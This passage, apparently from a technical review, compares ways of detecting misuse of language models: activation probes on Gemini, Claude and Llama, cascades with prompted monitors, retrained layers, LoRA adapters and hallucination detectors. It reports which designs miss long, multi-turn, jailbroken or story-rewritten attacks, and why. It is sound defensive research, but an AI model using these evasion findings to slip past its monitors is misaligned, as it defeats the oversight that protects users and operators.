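Kramár and colleagues tested these designs on requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They list 3,175 training examples, none of them long: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short ordinary prompts and 41 attacks that develop over several turns.

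The researchers deliberately made the test data different from the training data. They built long test prompts, close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens, by surrounding a request with public code repositories, placing attacks at the beginning, at the end or just before the last repository. The ordinary traffic used for training and testing came from different Google products. The test set also included harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked, and known jailbreaks, which are changes to a prompt that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. The researchers chose thresholds using only short attacks and short ordinary prompts.

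They summarized the nine error rates e_i in a weighted average,

E = Σ_i w_i e_i / Σ_i w_i

with stated weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. The table gives results for the main probes and for two language models that the researchers prompted to classify the same texts. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

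| Test data | Linear mean | Moving average | Attention | Attention, trained on long prompts | Rolling window (selected) | Rolling window, MultiMax scoring | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5 | 13.55 | 0.0 | 1.17 | 1.23 | 1.85 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
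| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.41 | 16.78 | 10.07 | 7.04 | 6.71 | 12.75 | 14.09 | 6.71 |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 8.20 | 75.41 | 3.28 | 4.92 | 11.48 | 11.48 | 19.67 | 13.11 |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69 | 11.37 | 9.98 | 9.40 | 8.58 | 8.12 | 8.58 | 16.01 |
| Long attacks missed | 99.13 | 1.73 | 87.88 | 1.34 | 3.03 | 1.73 | 6.06 | 13.42 |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.32 | 5.41 | 35.91 | 29.34 | 26.25 | 22.01 | 13.51 | 20.85 |
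| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.48 | 2.95 | 2.40 | 3.33 | 2.41 | 3.58 | 8.74 | 10.64 |
| Automated red teaming missed | 47.56 | 14.15 | 43.39 | 35.50 | 42.46 | 22.97 | 20.65 | 33.87 |
| Total error, as published | 6.18 | 8.63 | 3.53 | 2.38 | 2.64 | 2.50 | 2.04 | 2.21 |
| Total error, recomputed with the stated weights | 12.3 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

The designs differed most on long prompts. The linear mean probe missed 99.13% of long attacks and the attention probe missed 87.88%, although both caught most short ones. The rolling-window probe, which the researchers selected for further tests, missed 3.03%, and prompted Flash missed 6.06%. These percentages fit a test set of 231 long attacks, which would mean the rolling-window probe missed seven and Flash missed fourteen, a small difference in absolute terms.

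In Kramár and colleagues' results, attention probes raised no false alarms on long ordinary prompts and missed most attacks, as expected when a long text dilutes the signal, although the paper says these probes raise too many false alarms on long texts. The designs that rely on maximums alone did raise too many. One MultiMax probe flagged 7.76% of ordinary long prompts, and a version with twice as many heads flagged 82.14%. The moving-average probe missed few attacks of any kind, but it also flagged three quarters of the harmless security conversations.

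Training the same kind of attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, with the probe missing 1.34% of long attacks. But this training took 22 times the resources, because the activations for texts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the processors' memory. The rolling window gave most of the same benefit with short training examples.

The linear probes might have done better with different training settings. When the researchers used the same settings on public datasets with another model, a linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while an ordinary logistic regression from earlier work had about 0.95. They suspect that settings tuned for much larger probes caused the difference. The settings may explain part of the gap on known jailbreaks, but not the failure on long attacks, where the attention probe also failed.

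### Which monitor came first

In Kramár and colleagues' table, the rolling-window probe with MultiMax scoring has a total error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Pro. This contradicts their statement in the text that the probe outperforms all the language models.

The published totals also don't follow from the stated weights. They match a weight of 2 for missed attacks, not 5. For Flash, the error rates on ordinary prompts add up to 1.0, those on harmless security prompts to 33.8 and those on attacks to 57.5, and

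(50 × 1.0 + 2 × 33.8 + 2 × 57.5) / 114 = 2.04

With the stated weight of 5, the result is 3.1%. Flash still ranks first by that calculation, but the rolling-window probe with MultiMax scoring overtakes Pro.

The ranking depends on the weights because some monitors miss more attacks and others raise more false alarms. An earlier version of the metric gave missed attacks a fifth as much weight, and the researchers reset the thresholds to suit it. The selected probe then had a total error of 0.88%, ahead of Pro at 0.94% and Flash at 1.32%, but it missed 70% of the automated red-teaming prompts. The prompted models had no threshold to reset, because they answered only yes or no. Operators should look at the separate error rates and weight each kind of mistake by the harm it would do in their own service.

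Differences among the best probes are too small to matter. The researchers resampled their training runs to estimate how often one design would beat another if they repeated the whole selection. The selected probe beat the ordinary attention probe more than 99% of the time, but it beat the best design found by AlphaEvolve only 51% of the time. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the improvements. It tried about 2,500 designs and also arrived at pooling by maximum, though it had some long prompts to learn from during the search.

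### Attacks rewritten as stories

For the automated red-teaming column, Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro hide each attack inside a narrative. Rewriting can make a request harmless by accident, so another model checked the answers. An attack counted only if Gemini's answer to it was at least as harmful as the answer a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request.

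The selected probe missed 42.46% of these prompts and Flash missed 20.65%. In the final version of the test, which the researchers call adaptive, the attacking model had one attempt and no feedback. They had first given it ten turns, telling it after each whether the attempt had got past the monitor and obtained a harmful answer, but this worked no better than repeating the first turn with fresh randomness. The miss rates therefore come from a fairly simple attack, and someone who studies a particular probe may evade it more often.

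### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

The researchers also combined the probe with a prompted language model in the two-threshold cascade described earlier, where the probe decides the clear cases alone. To find good thresholds, they started with the language model deciding every case and sorted the cases by probe score. They then calculated how the total error would change if the probe instead labeled the lowest-scoring cases harmless or the highest-scoring ones harmful, and first made the switches that added the least error. Some switches even reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

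With Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues say in one place that 8% of cases went to Flash and in another that about 3% did, and the lower figure fits the cost better. The saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy, because they compared thresholds on the test data and the error bars overlap widely. Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every level of spending, even though they left its reasoning out of the cost.

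Google has since put probes for cyber misuse into its public Gemini services. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes monitoring the company's internal traffic in the same order, first with activation probes and then with a model-based reviewer.

### Probes for high-stakes conversations

Long prompts containing a short attack are a special case, and other designs work better for other targets. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognize high-stakes conversations, such as those about medical or investment advice, where a model's answers could have serious consequences. These conversations needn't involve misbehavior, but flagging them helps an operator decide where to look more closely.

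GPT-4o wrote the training conversations. Its first attempts relied too much on certain words, so it was asked to invent situations first and then write messages in varied tones, lengths and languages. The probes were tested on six other datasets, including medical notes, mental health posts and conversations in which a model uses tools. GPT-4o also labeled these datasets, so the probes may have learned its particular idea of high stakes, though its labels mostly matched human checks.

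Attention pooling did best on the development data, but only slightly better than the plain mean. Probes that used a maximum did worse on most datasets, and a probe that used only the last token consistently did poorly. The researchers say this is because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. Length probably matters too, since none of their texts exceeded about 4,000 tokens, while the Gemini test used texts more than 200 times as long. A builder should choose the pooling rule based on how the evidence is spread over the text.

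McKenzie and colleagues compared the probes with prompted and fine-tuned language models. They asked each prompted model whether a conversation was high-stakes and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers. To fine-tune a model, they replaced its last layer with a classifier and retrained the whole network on the same synthetic conversations. The probes' mean AUROC exceeded 0.91, which was about the same as for prompted or fine-tuned models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Prompted models with 27 and 70 billion parameters did better. At a 1% false positive rate, the best language model found 55% of high-stakes conversations and the best probe found 43%.

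The difference in compute is much larger than the difference in accuracy. The researchers estimate that an attention probe needs about 16,000 operations per token, compared with 16 billion for an 8-billion-parameter monitor and 140 billion for a 70-billion-parameter monitor.

The fine-tuned monitors are a less reliable comparison because their performance depended heavily on training details. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3, changing the number of batches combined before each update raised the AUROC on the tool-use data from below 0.7 to around 0.9. This model scored lower than the probes, but it also scored lower than a smaller fine-tuned model, so the cause may be inadequate tuning rather than the amount of adaptation.

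Examples from the intended application improved the probes considerably. Adding just 32 of them after the synthetic training raised the AUROC, and with more examples, the probes outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers did not give the fine-tuned monitors the same examples, so it's unclear which kind of monitor would benefit more from them.

They also tried a cascade with a different rule, which sent a language model the cases closest to the median probe score and averaged its score with the probe's. Using a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model on 40% of the cases, the cascade performed as well as that model did on all of them.

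Handwritten tests exposed some weaknesses in the probe. It classified a question about leaving through emergency exit doors with a food delivery as high-stakes until the researchers removed the word "emergency". It scored a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona, followed by instructions for harassing people on the street, too low given the second half. In a prompt about a signal jammer, it gave the word "jammer" a high score but put most of its attention on "research" and "purposes", which lowered the overall score.

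Attention pooling also has more parameters to learn than mean pooling, which can be a disadvantage. McKenzie and colleagues' mean probe did best when training data were scarce. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), attention pooling did worse than mean pooling in every configuration tested. Giving the rare harmful examples equal weight helped a good deal but did not close the gap.

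Good results on one model also don't guarantee good results on another. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for probes trained on the same synthetic data but on a different monitored model. On Anthropic's collection of conversations about harm, an attention probe reached an AUROC of 0.755 and a mean probe 0.774, compared with about 0.96 for the original attention probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The size of the monitored model may account for the difference.

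### A probe with memory

All five pooling rules follow a fixed scheme. Alfano and colleagues instead used a small recurrent network that updates a state of 128 numbers at every token. It resembles the moving average above, except that the rate of forgetting is learned and depends on the token.

They also used finer labels. A language model divided each recorded conversation into segments, such as one request or one action, and labeled each segment separately, producing about a million training labels. The training loss, adapted from Anthropic's, gives the most weight to the highest-scoring tokens in each segment. To isolate the effect of the labels, the researchers trained otherwise identical probes with one label per conversation. They measured AUROC over false positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that 0.5 is still chance. At finding harmful requests within a conversation, the probes trained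 on segment labels scored 0.900 and those trained on conversation labels scored 0.641. At deciding whether a conversation contained any harm, the probes trained on conversation labels did slightly better, scoring 0.958 compared with 0.947.

When trained on segment labels, the recurrent probe scored 0.884 at locating harmful segments, compared with 0.835 for a probe that treats each token separately and 0.786 for an attention probe. With 10,000 labeled segments, the recurrent and per-token probes had scored about the same, so the more complex recurrent probe did better only with a large dataset.

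At the 5% setting, the recurrent probe caught 93.1% of harmful segments, while Kimi K3, a large language model prompted to judge each segment, caught 72.7%. The probe also flagged more harmless segments, 10.8% compared with 7.2%. When flagging whole conversations, the probe caught 94.1% and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%, so the probe's advantage is in locating the harm within a conversation. The probe was also trained on a million labels from the same kind of data, while Kimi K3 had only instructions. On isolated requests from a public cybersecurity test, Kimi K3 and two other language models outperformed the probe at low false positive rates.

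### Errors that probe design can fix

Rolling-window pooling reliably fixes dilution, and finer labels fix poor localization, both without changing the monitored model. Rewritten attacks are harder to handle. In the Gemini study, replacing ordinary attention with a rolling window cut the share of long attacks missed from 87.88% to 3.03%, but the share of red-teaming prompts missed fell only from 43.39% to 42.46%. MultiMax scoring cut the share of red-teaming prompts missed to 22.97%, but Kramár and colleagues did not select it because its total error varied too much between seeds.

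Gemini 2.5 Flash was both the monitored model and one of the prompted monitors. When asked directly, it recognized 79% of the rewritten attacks, while the selected probe on its activations recognized 58%. The model can evidently make many of the distinctions that the probe misses. However, it may make them only when asked, in which case no pooling rule could recover them from its activations during an ordinary conversation.

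## Retraining a few layers or adding small adapters

If a probe on a model's activations misses an attack that the model recognizes when asked directly, adding a little more trained computation may help the monitor catch it. Builders can retrain a copy of the model's last layers, which leaves the deployed model unchanged, or add LoRA weights to the layers below the probe, which can change the model's answers.

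### Branching off at a late layer

A branch starts from the activations at a chosen layer, h. The original upper layers turn h into the answer, and their retrained copy turns the same h into a score:

answer = upper(h), score = upper′(h)

The model computes h only once, and the builder can replace upper′ at any time without touching the deployed weights.

A retrained layer's attention can combine evidence from anywhere in the conversation, and the rest of the layer can respond to combinations of features that a weighted sum would treat separately.

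In an illustrative calculation by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, a probe that reads the activations after an appended question adds 3% to the monitored model's computation. A monitor with one retrained layer needs the same question and adds 4.25% in total, so the layer itself accounts for only 1.25%. At 1.25% per layer, retraining 16 layers would bring the total to 23%, about as much as running a separate model a quarter of the size.

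The best layer to branch from depends on the model. In early experiments at Anthropic, linear probes worked well up to the final layer, which is why the team retrained so few layers. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, got a different result with a 32-layer model at the company Reflection. They fitted a probe at every layer and measured the area under the curve for false positive rates up to 10%. At layer 18 the probes scored 0.770 on harmful requests and 0.619 on harmful responses, but after the last layer they scored only 0.696 and 0.512. A branch from the top of that model would start from less useful activations. Before training a branch, developers can check where to start it by fitting a linear probe at each layer, which takes little compute.

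### Anthropic's test of reused layers

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues wanted to detect prompts that seek help with biological weapons. They trained on about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful, that Claude models wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden content. They then automatically disguised many of the prompts with jailbreak templates, ciphers, other languages or a pre-written start to the model's answer.

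About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were dangerous biology questions disguised with transformations, some of which did not occur in the training data. The other 2,500 came from people Anthropic had invited to break an earlier safety system, and each of these prompts had drawn a harmful answer from the model under attack. Many of the harmless test prompts look dangerous, so false positive rates are higher in this test than they would be on ordinary traffic.

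The researchers scored each classifier with the log-scaled AUROC described earlier, which gives false positive rates from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as those from 1% to 10%. In ordinary AUROC, the range from 0.1% to 1% takes up less than 1% of the horizontal axis.

For comparison, they trained four smaller models from the same family as dedicated classifiers on the same data. Running these takes about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute as running the monitored model. They also trained all the weights of a copy of the monitored model.

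The probes did well for the compute they used. A moving-average probe and a probe on the appended question performed about equally, between the 2% and 9% classifiers. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest classifier, probably because long prompts diluted the signal.

Retraining one layer roughly matched the 25% classifier at about a sixth of its illustrative cost. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers did not clearly improve on this. All these versions scored slightly below the fully trained copy, and they differed from one another no more than repeated runs did when the data order changed.

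The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, makes it harder to compare classifiers with different numbers of trained layers. The best rate depended strongly on how many layers the researchers trained, so they set it in inverse proportion to that number and used small batches to limit the harm from a poorly chosen rate. Tuning the rate separately for each version might have revealed a small trend. The smaller classifiers might also have done better with more training data or with distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger one's outputs.

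The people who wrote the 2,500 prompts were attacking other Claude models behind other classifiers and knew nothing of the methods in this study, so nobody attacked these classifiers directly. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes could compare less favorably under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model the attacker is manipulating.

### Higher validation loss, equal test performance

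Surprisingly, the partially retrained models had much higher cross-entropy loss on new examples of the same kind as their training data than fully trained models with the same test performance. Their loss was about as high as that of much smaller models, which did far worse on the test.

Loss and AUROC measure different things, which may be part of the explanation. Suppose one monitor gives a harmful prompt a score of 0.99 and a harmless one 0.01, while another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Both rank the two prompts correctly, but the average loss is 0.01 for the first monitor and 0.51 for the second. This cannot be the full explanation, because the small models had similar losses and ranked the test prompts badly.

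Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggest that the branch benefits from the larger model's representations, which also work for unfamiliar prompts. On their account, full training mostly improves the fit to synthetic prompts like those used in training. This did little to help detect new jailbreaks, but it did no visible harm, since the fully trained copy still scored slightly higher. The result is evidence against the expectation that more adaptation reduces robustness, at least for a fixed set of attacks. It also means that a builder who used validation loss to choose between a branch and a small dedicated classifier could easily pick the worse monitor.

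### Using the branch as a first stage

The researchers also tried each low-compute classifier as the first stage of a cascade, with the fully trained copy as the second. Probes and the one-layer branch were better first stages than the small dedicated models at every level of compute. The best cascade cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance.

The branch was generally the best first stage, but the moving-average probe was better when the whole system had to stay below 5% of the monitored model's computation, because the branch uses most of that itself. If the second stage uses as much computation as the monitored model, a 5% limit lets a probe that uses 0.1% send 4.9% of harmless prompts to the second stage, while a branch that uses 4.25% can send only 0.75%. With a 10% limit, the shares are 9.9% and 5.75%, and the branch's better ranking can make up for the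 difference.

Some cascades scored slightly higher than the more compute-intensive classifier alone. The two stages make different mistakes, so a lenient first stage removes more false alarms than real attacks, at least while nobody is targeting it. Anthropic has since combined probes with a two-stage design in a production system. *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this system increases compute use by about 1%.

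### Small networks beside a frozen model

A builder can also train a small new network that runs alongside the model and takes in its activations at many layers. *LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed a related design, with low-rank adapters on a separate path so that the chat model's answers stay the same. It reports 100 to 1,000 times fewer additional parameters than earlier guards. However, Alderete and colleagues point out that the fully fine-tuned guard in *LoRA-Guard*'s comparison had a different base model and different training data.

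*Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues at Apple, 2025) compares three levels of adaptation: a linear probe, a side network (a shrunken version of the base model with connections from every one of its layers), and a full-size copy of the base model fine-tuned with LoRA. The table gives the range of AUROC over four base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

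| Detection task | Linear probe | Side network | Full-size LoRA classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 0.88–0.92 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.90–0.94 |
| Harmful responses | 0.85–0.91 | 0.92–0.93 | 0.91–0.94 |
| Factual errors in summaries | 0.62–0.83 | 0.88–0.90 | 0.88–0.93 |
| Added computation | under 1% | under 1% | 100% |

The side network gained little on harmful prompts but a lot on summaries, where the classifier has to compare two texts. The gain on summaries came from the monitored model's activations, since separate networks of about the same size that received only text scored 0.59 to 0.62 there. But Krishna and colleagues trained and tested on the same datasets, so their results don't show which design transfers best to new ones.

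Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026) has more varied tests. It weights the activations of several layers at each token and passes them either to a classifier that treats each position separately or to a module that also keeps a memory of earlier tokens. On Qwen3.5-9B, memory raised the average F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, from 0.822 to 0.836 for harmful requests. A dedicated 8-billion-parameter guard scored 0.834. For harmful responses, where the harm develops over many tokens, the better of two memory modules raised F1 from 0.795 to 0.860. But on cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, the version without memory scored 0.833, higher than the two memory modules at 0.789 and 0.773. PGuard added 0.82% to 2.26% overhead when serving a model with 122 billion parameters. The jailbreak tests used fixed collections of prompts, not attacks designed against PGuard.

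### Training LoRA weights together with a probe

LoRA can change the activations before they reach the probe. The most detailed measurements concern hallucination, when a model makes up a name, date or citation. Hallucination is related to deception but differs from it, because a model can invent a date without representing it as false. A detector that picks up uncertainty would find many hallucinations but miss a confident lie.

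Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, had models write long, detailed answers and used Claude with web search to check each name, date and citation. They trained a linear probe at a layer 95% of the way up the network, with and without LoRA weights in all the layers below it. The training loss covered every token at first, then gradually shifted to the highest-scoring token in each checked phrase, because in a phrase such as "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong.

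Each table cell gives AUROC, then recall at a 10% false positive rate. The medical and mathematics questions come from datasets not used in training.

| Test data | Llama 8B, linear | Llama 8B, LoRA | Llama 70B, linear | Llama 70B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.854, 59% | 0.894, 68% | 0.867, 65% | 0.905, 72% |
| Medical answers (new) | 0.856, 58% | 0.896, 68% | 0.873, 65% | 0.906, 71% |
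| Trivia answers | 0.918, 76% | 0.965, 91% | 0.948, 86% | 0.983, 95% |
| Mathematics (new) | 0.845, 57% | 0.885, 69% | 0.864, 69% | 0.875, 65% |

The gain from LoRA was nearly as large on new medical questions as on familiar material, so the extra training did not make the detector generalize worse. The exception was mathematics with the larger model, where recall fell from 69% to 65%, but that test had only 500 problems, too few to draw a firm conclusion from the drop.

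The probes also worked on text from other models. When Obeso and colleagues used a LoRA probe on one model to read another model's answers, AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on the first model's own answers. The probes must therefore rely largely on features of the text and on knowledge stored in the model reading it, not on traces specific to the model that wrote it.

Errors in the labels make small differences in scores less reliable. In a test with 904 planted errors, the labeling system found 81% and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged phrases. A LoRA probe has more capacity than a linear one to learn the system's systematic errors, and the test labels contain the same errors. Scores were slightly higher with labels from a stronger Claude model, which is reassuring, though the two Claude models may share some errors.

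The benefit of LoRA also depends on where it is used in the detection process. Obeso and colleagues also used LoRA to train the models to answer yes or no when asked whether one of their own sentences contained a hallucination. This was only marginally better than asking the unmodified models, which reached an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers.

### What the adapters do to the model's answers

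Krishna and colleagues point out that LoRA changes the model's intermediate activations, so the classifier can't reuse the computation behind the original answer. The operator can run the conversation a second time with the LoRA weights switched on, which roughly doubles the computation, or leave them on while the model writes, which adds almost no computation but lets the detector's training alter what users read.

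Obeso and colleagues measured this second option on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. They tried adding a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = (1 − λ) × probe loss + λ × penalty

One version of the penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how far the adapted model's next-token probabilities move from the original's, where zero means no change. In the table, "preferred" is how often GPT-4.1 chose the adapted model's answer over the original's, and 50% means no difference. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

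| Detector | KL divergence | Preferred | MMLU | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| LoRA, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.051 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

Without a penalty, the adapters did serious damage. A penalty of λ = 0.5 eliminated the damage on these measures, and the detector kept 90% of its gain over the linear probe. But the main accuracy results come from versions with a weak penalty of a different kind, and on the 8-billion-parameter model that setting lowered the preference rate to 34.4%. An operator who wants to leave the adapters on should expect the slightly lower accuracy of the strongly penalized version.

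None of these measures covers refusals of harmful requests or other safety behavior. An average over ordinary prompts could hide a change in the rare situations a misbehavior monitor is meant to catch, so the operator would have to rerun the model's safety tests with the adapters on.

### Training the model and the detector together

In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) deliberately change the model whose hallucinations they want to detect. Their models answer questions from supplied documents, and a hallucination is anything the documents don't support. They attach a small neural network to the middle layer and train it together with LoRA weights on the sum of two losses, one for predicting the next token and one for labeling hallucinated tokens. Both losses adjust the LoRA weights, so training pushes the model toward activations in which supported and unsupported statements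 are easier to tell apart.

On Llama-2-7B, the AUROC for separating the two kinds of token at the middle layer rose from 0.789 to 0.896. The share of answers with hallucinations fell from 57% to 13%, largely because the model more often declined questions that the documents couldn't answer. Fine-tuning on correct answers alone lowered the share only to 44%, so much of the drop came from the detection loss. Qwen3-4B, a newer model, had less room to improve, and its share fell from 5.6% to 3.6%.

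Keeping the model able to write answers only slightly reduced the detector's performance. On Qwen3-4B, the joint version reached an AUROC of 0.927. When Ridder and colleagues trained for detection only, the AUROC was 0.931, and it rose to 0.937 when they also moved the detector to the last layer.

The evidence on transfer is mixed. On two outside datasets, the joint detector scored 0.903 and 0.770 per token, while a LoRA probe from Obeso and colleagues scored 0.701 and 0.764. For whole answers, the LoRA probe scored higher on two of the three outside datasets. The two detectors differ in base model, training data and definition of hallucination, and the comparison includes no probe trained on the frozen Qwen3-4B with the same examples. Ridder and colleagues conclude that joint training gives more robust signals than probing a finished model, but these results can't separate the effect of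 joint training from the other differences. Ridder and colleagues also did not check how the training affected the model's performance on unrelated tasks.

### When to go beyond a frozen probe

A branch is worth trying when a well-designed probe misses cases that the model gets right when asked, and better training examples and pooling haven't closed the gap. The builder should start with one layer, train it several times with the data in different orders, and test it on prompts from new sources. Retraining more layers makes sense only if the gain is larger than the variation between runs.

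In a cascade, the branch also has to offset its extra compute by sending fewer cases to the second stage. With the illustrative figures, it needs more compute than a moving-average probe, by 4.15% of what the monitored model uses. If the second stage uses as much compute as the monitored model, the branch breaks even when it passes on 4.15 percentage points less of the traffic than the probe at the same recall. If the second stage uses a quarter as much, the reduction has to be 16.6 points, which is impossible when the probe passes on 10% of traffic.

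Operators need a stronger reason to add LoRA weights inside the monitored model. This approach suits an operator who has the compute for a second pass, or who will train with a strong KL penalty and then repeat the model's safety tests. Joint training makes sense only when the operator wants to change the model's behavior as well as monitor it.

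## Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning

LoRA can also adapt a monitor that runs as a separate network, where the adapters cannot affect the answers users receive. The main alternative there is full fine-tuning. Most published comparisons can't show which of the two detects more misbehavior or which does better on unfamiliar prompts, because other things change along with the number of trained weights.

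*Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compares safety classifiers on 563,216 question-answer pairs. On unfamiliar data, a small fine-tuned network did better than Llama Guard 3 and 4, much larger safety classifiers from Meta, but worse than the strongest judges in the test. These results help someone choose among finished products, but a builder can't tell which differences mattered because the classifiers vary in size, architecture, training data, output format and amount of adaptation.

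### How the learning rate can pick the winner

The learning rate is easy to overlook because many researchers copy it from earlier work. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 papers on LoRA and its variants and found that 46 used a single fixed rate. They then searched thoroughly for the best learning rate for LoRA and each of nine variants. On one small model, the best results of all ten methods were within 0.84 percentage points of one another.

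One of their experiments shows that comparing two methods at a single learning rate can make either one look clearly better. PiSSA is a variant of LoRA that starts from the strongest components of the original weights. At a rate of 0.000036, a model trained with PiSSA solved 15.6% of a set of mathematics problems and one trained with standard LoRA solved 10.8%. At 0.0011, the PiSSA model solved 15.5% and the LoRA model 19.8%. With each method at its own best rate, the scores were 20.7% for PiSSA and 20.5% for LoRA.

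LoRA and full fine-tuning need even more different learning rates. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, searched for the best rate in every condition and found that LoRA's was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. The company's *lora primer* warns that people often keep their old rate when they switch from full fine-tuning, which makes LoRA look worse than it is.

Chance can also distort comparisons with only one training run per method. Alderete and colleagues cite simulations in which about one in ten such comparisons showed an improvement that didn't exist, and three in four missed a real one.

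### The Ettin study

Alderete and colleagues tried to remove these problems in an October 2026 study. They work at Fiddler AI, which sells monitoring for AI systems, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. But they set their analysis plans before the runs, and they report that one of their main predictions failed.

The experiments used an encoder and a decoder from Ettin, a family of small language models that come in matched pairs. Each has about 400 million parameters and 28 layers, and both learned from the same text. In the decoder, as in a chat model, each token's vector draws only on that token and earlier ones, while in the encoder it can also draw on later tokens.

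The task was to label a user's prompt as safe or unsafe. The prompts came from Aegis 2.0, a human-labeled collection, with 29,095 for training and 1,709 for testing. The researchers had removed 219 other test prompts that also appeared in the training data, 34 of them with contradictory labels. LoRA trained 8.1 million weights, while full fine-tuning trained all 396 million.

The networks answered in one of three ways: through a new classification layer with two outputs, by generating the word "safe" or "unsafe", or by generating that word followed by a one-sentence reason. The encoder could use only the classification layer, which left eight combinations of network, answer format and training method. Alderete and colleagues trained each combination with 15 random seeds, except the two with reasons, which had nine usable seeds.

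They took their learning rates from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024), using 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. At these preset rates, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2.06 points of balanced accuracy on the encoder. On the decoder, it beat LoRA by 2.75 points with a classification layer and by 2.65 points when the decoder answered with a generated word. The choice of network made a larger difference, with the encoder beating the decoder by 3.86 points when both were fully fine-tuned.

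### Testing whether two methods are equivalent

Alderete and colleagues used an equivalence test because an ordinary significance test that finds no difference between two methods doesn't prove they are equal. There may simply have been too few runs. Before any runs, they chose to treat the methods as equally accurate within a margin of 2 points. That is roughly two standard errors, since a single run's score on 1,709 prompts has a standard error of about 0.9 points.

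The test puts a 90% confidence interval around the difference d between the two averages:

d ± 1.70 × √((s₁² + s₂²)/n)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations across seeds, n is the number of seeds per method, and 1.70 is the value from statistical tables for n = 15. If the whole interval lies between −2 and 2, the methods count as equivalent. If it lies entirely outside that range, they count as different. If it crosses a boundary, the test is inconclusive.

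On the encoder at preset rates, the standard deviations were 1.99 for LoRA and 0.39 for full fine-tuning, which gives an interval of 2.06 ± 0.89 (1.17 to 2.95) for full fine-tuning's lead. The interval excludes zero, so full fine-tuning was ahead, but it includes the 2-point margin, so it's unclear whether the lead is small enough to ignore. The methods would have been equivalent with a 3-point margin but not with a 1-point margin, so researchers who choose the margin after seeing the results can choose the conclusion.

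### The same search for both methods

Alderete and colleagues then trained the encoder at six learning rates for each method, with five seeds per rate, and tested the trained encoders on separate validation prompts. The table shows balanced accuracy.

| Learning rate, relative to the preset | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 86.3% | 85.9% |
| 1/4 (chosen) | 86.9% | 86.8% |
| 1/2 | 86.2% | 86.8% |
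| 1 | 83.6% | 86.6% |
| 2.5 | 80.5% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 83.2% |

The preset learning rate was nearly ideal for full fine-tuning but too high for LoRA, which lost accuracy much faster as the rate rose. The researchers repeated the main test at the learning rate chosen for each method, with 15 new runs per method. LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%. The interval for full fine-tuning's score minus LoRA's ran from −0.75 to 0.00 points, so the two methods were equivalent even with a margin of 1 point. The standard deviation of LoRA's scores across seeds also fell, from 1.99 to 0.65 points.

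LoRA's scale factor may explain why the preset rate was too high. Biderman and colleagues multiplied the adapter's output by 2, while Alderete and colleagues multiplied it by 16 in the Ettin study. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, the first updates to the network grow in proportion to both the scale factor and the learning rate. At the same rank and learning rate, the first updates in the Ettin study would therefore have been eight times as large. Using an eighth of the preset rate would offset this, and LoRA did best at between an eighth and a half of that rate. Neither group makes this connection, and their models and data also differ. Still, anyone who copies a learning rate should check that the scale factor is the same.

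The decoder never went through the full search. In a smaller check, halving LoRA's learning rate raised the accuracy of the decoder with a generated word by 1.67 points, which would cut full fine-tuning's lead there from 2.65 points to about 1.

### Training the monitor to give reasons

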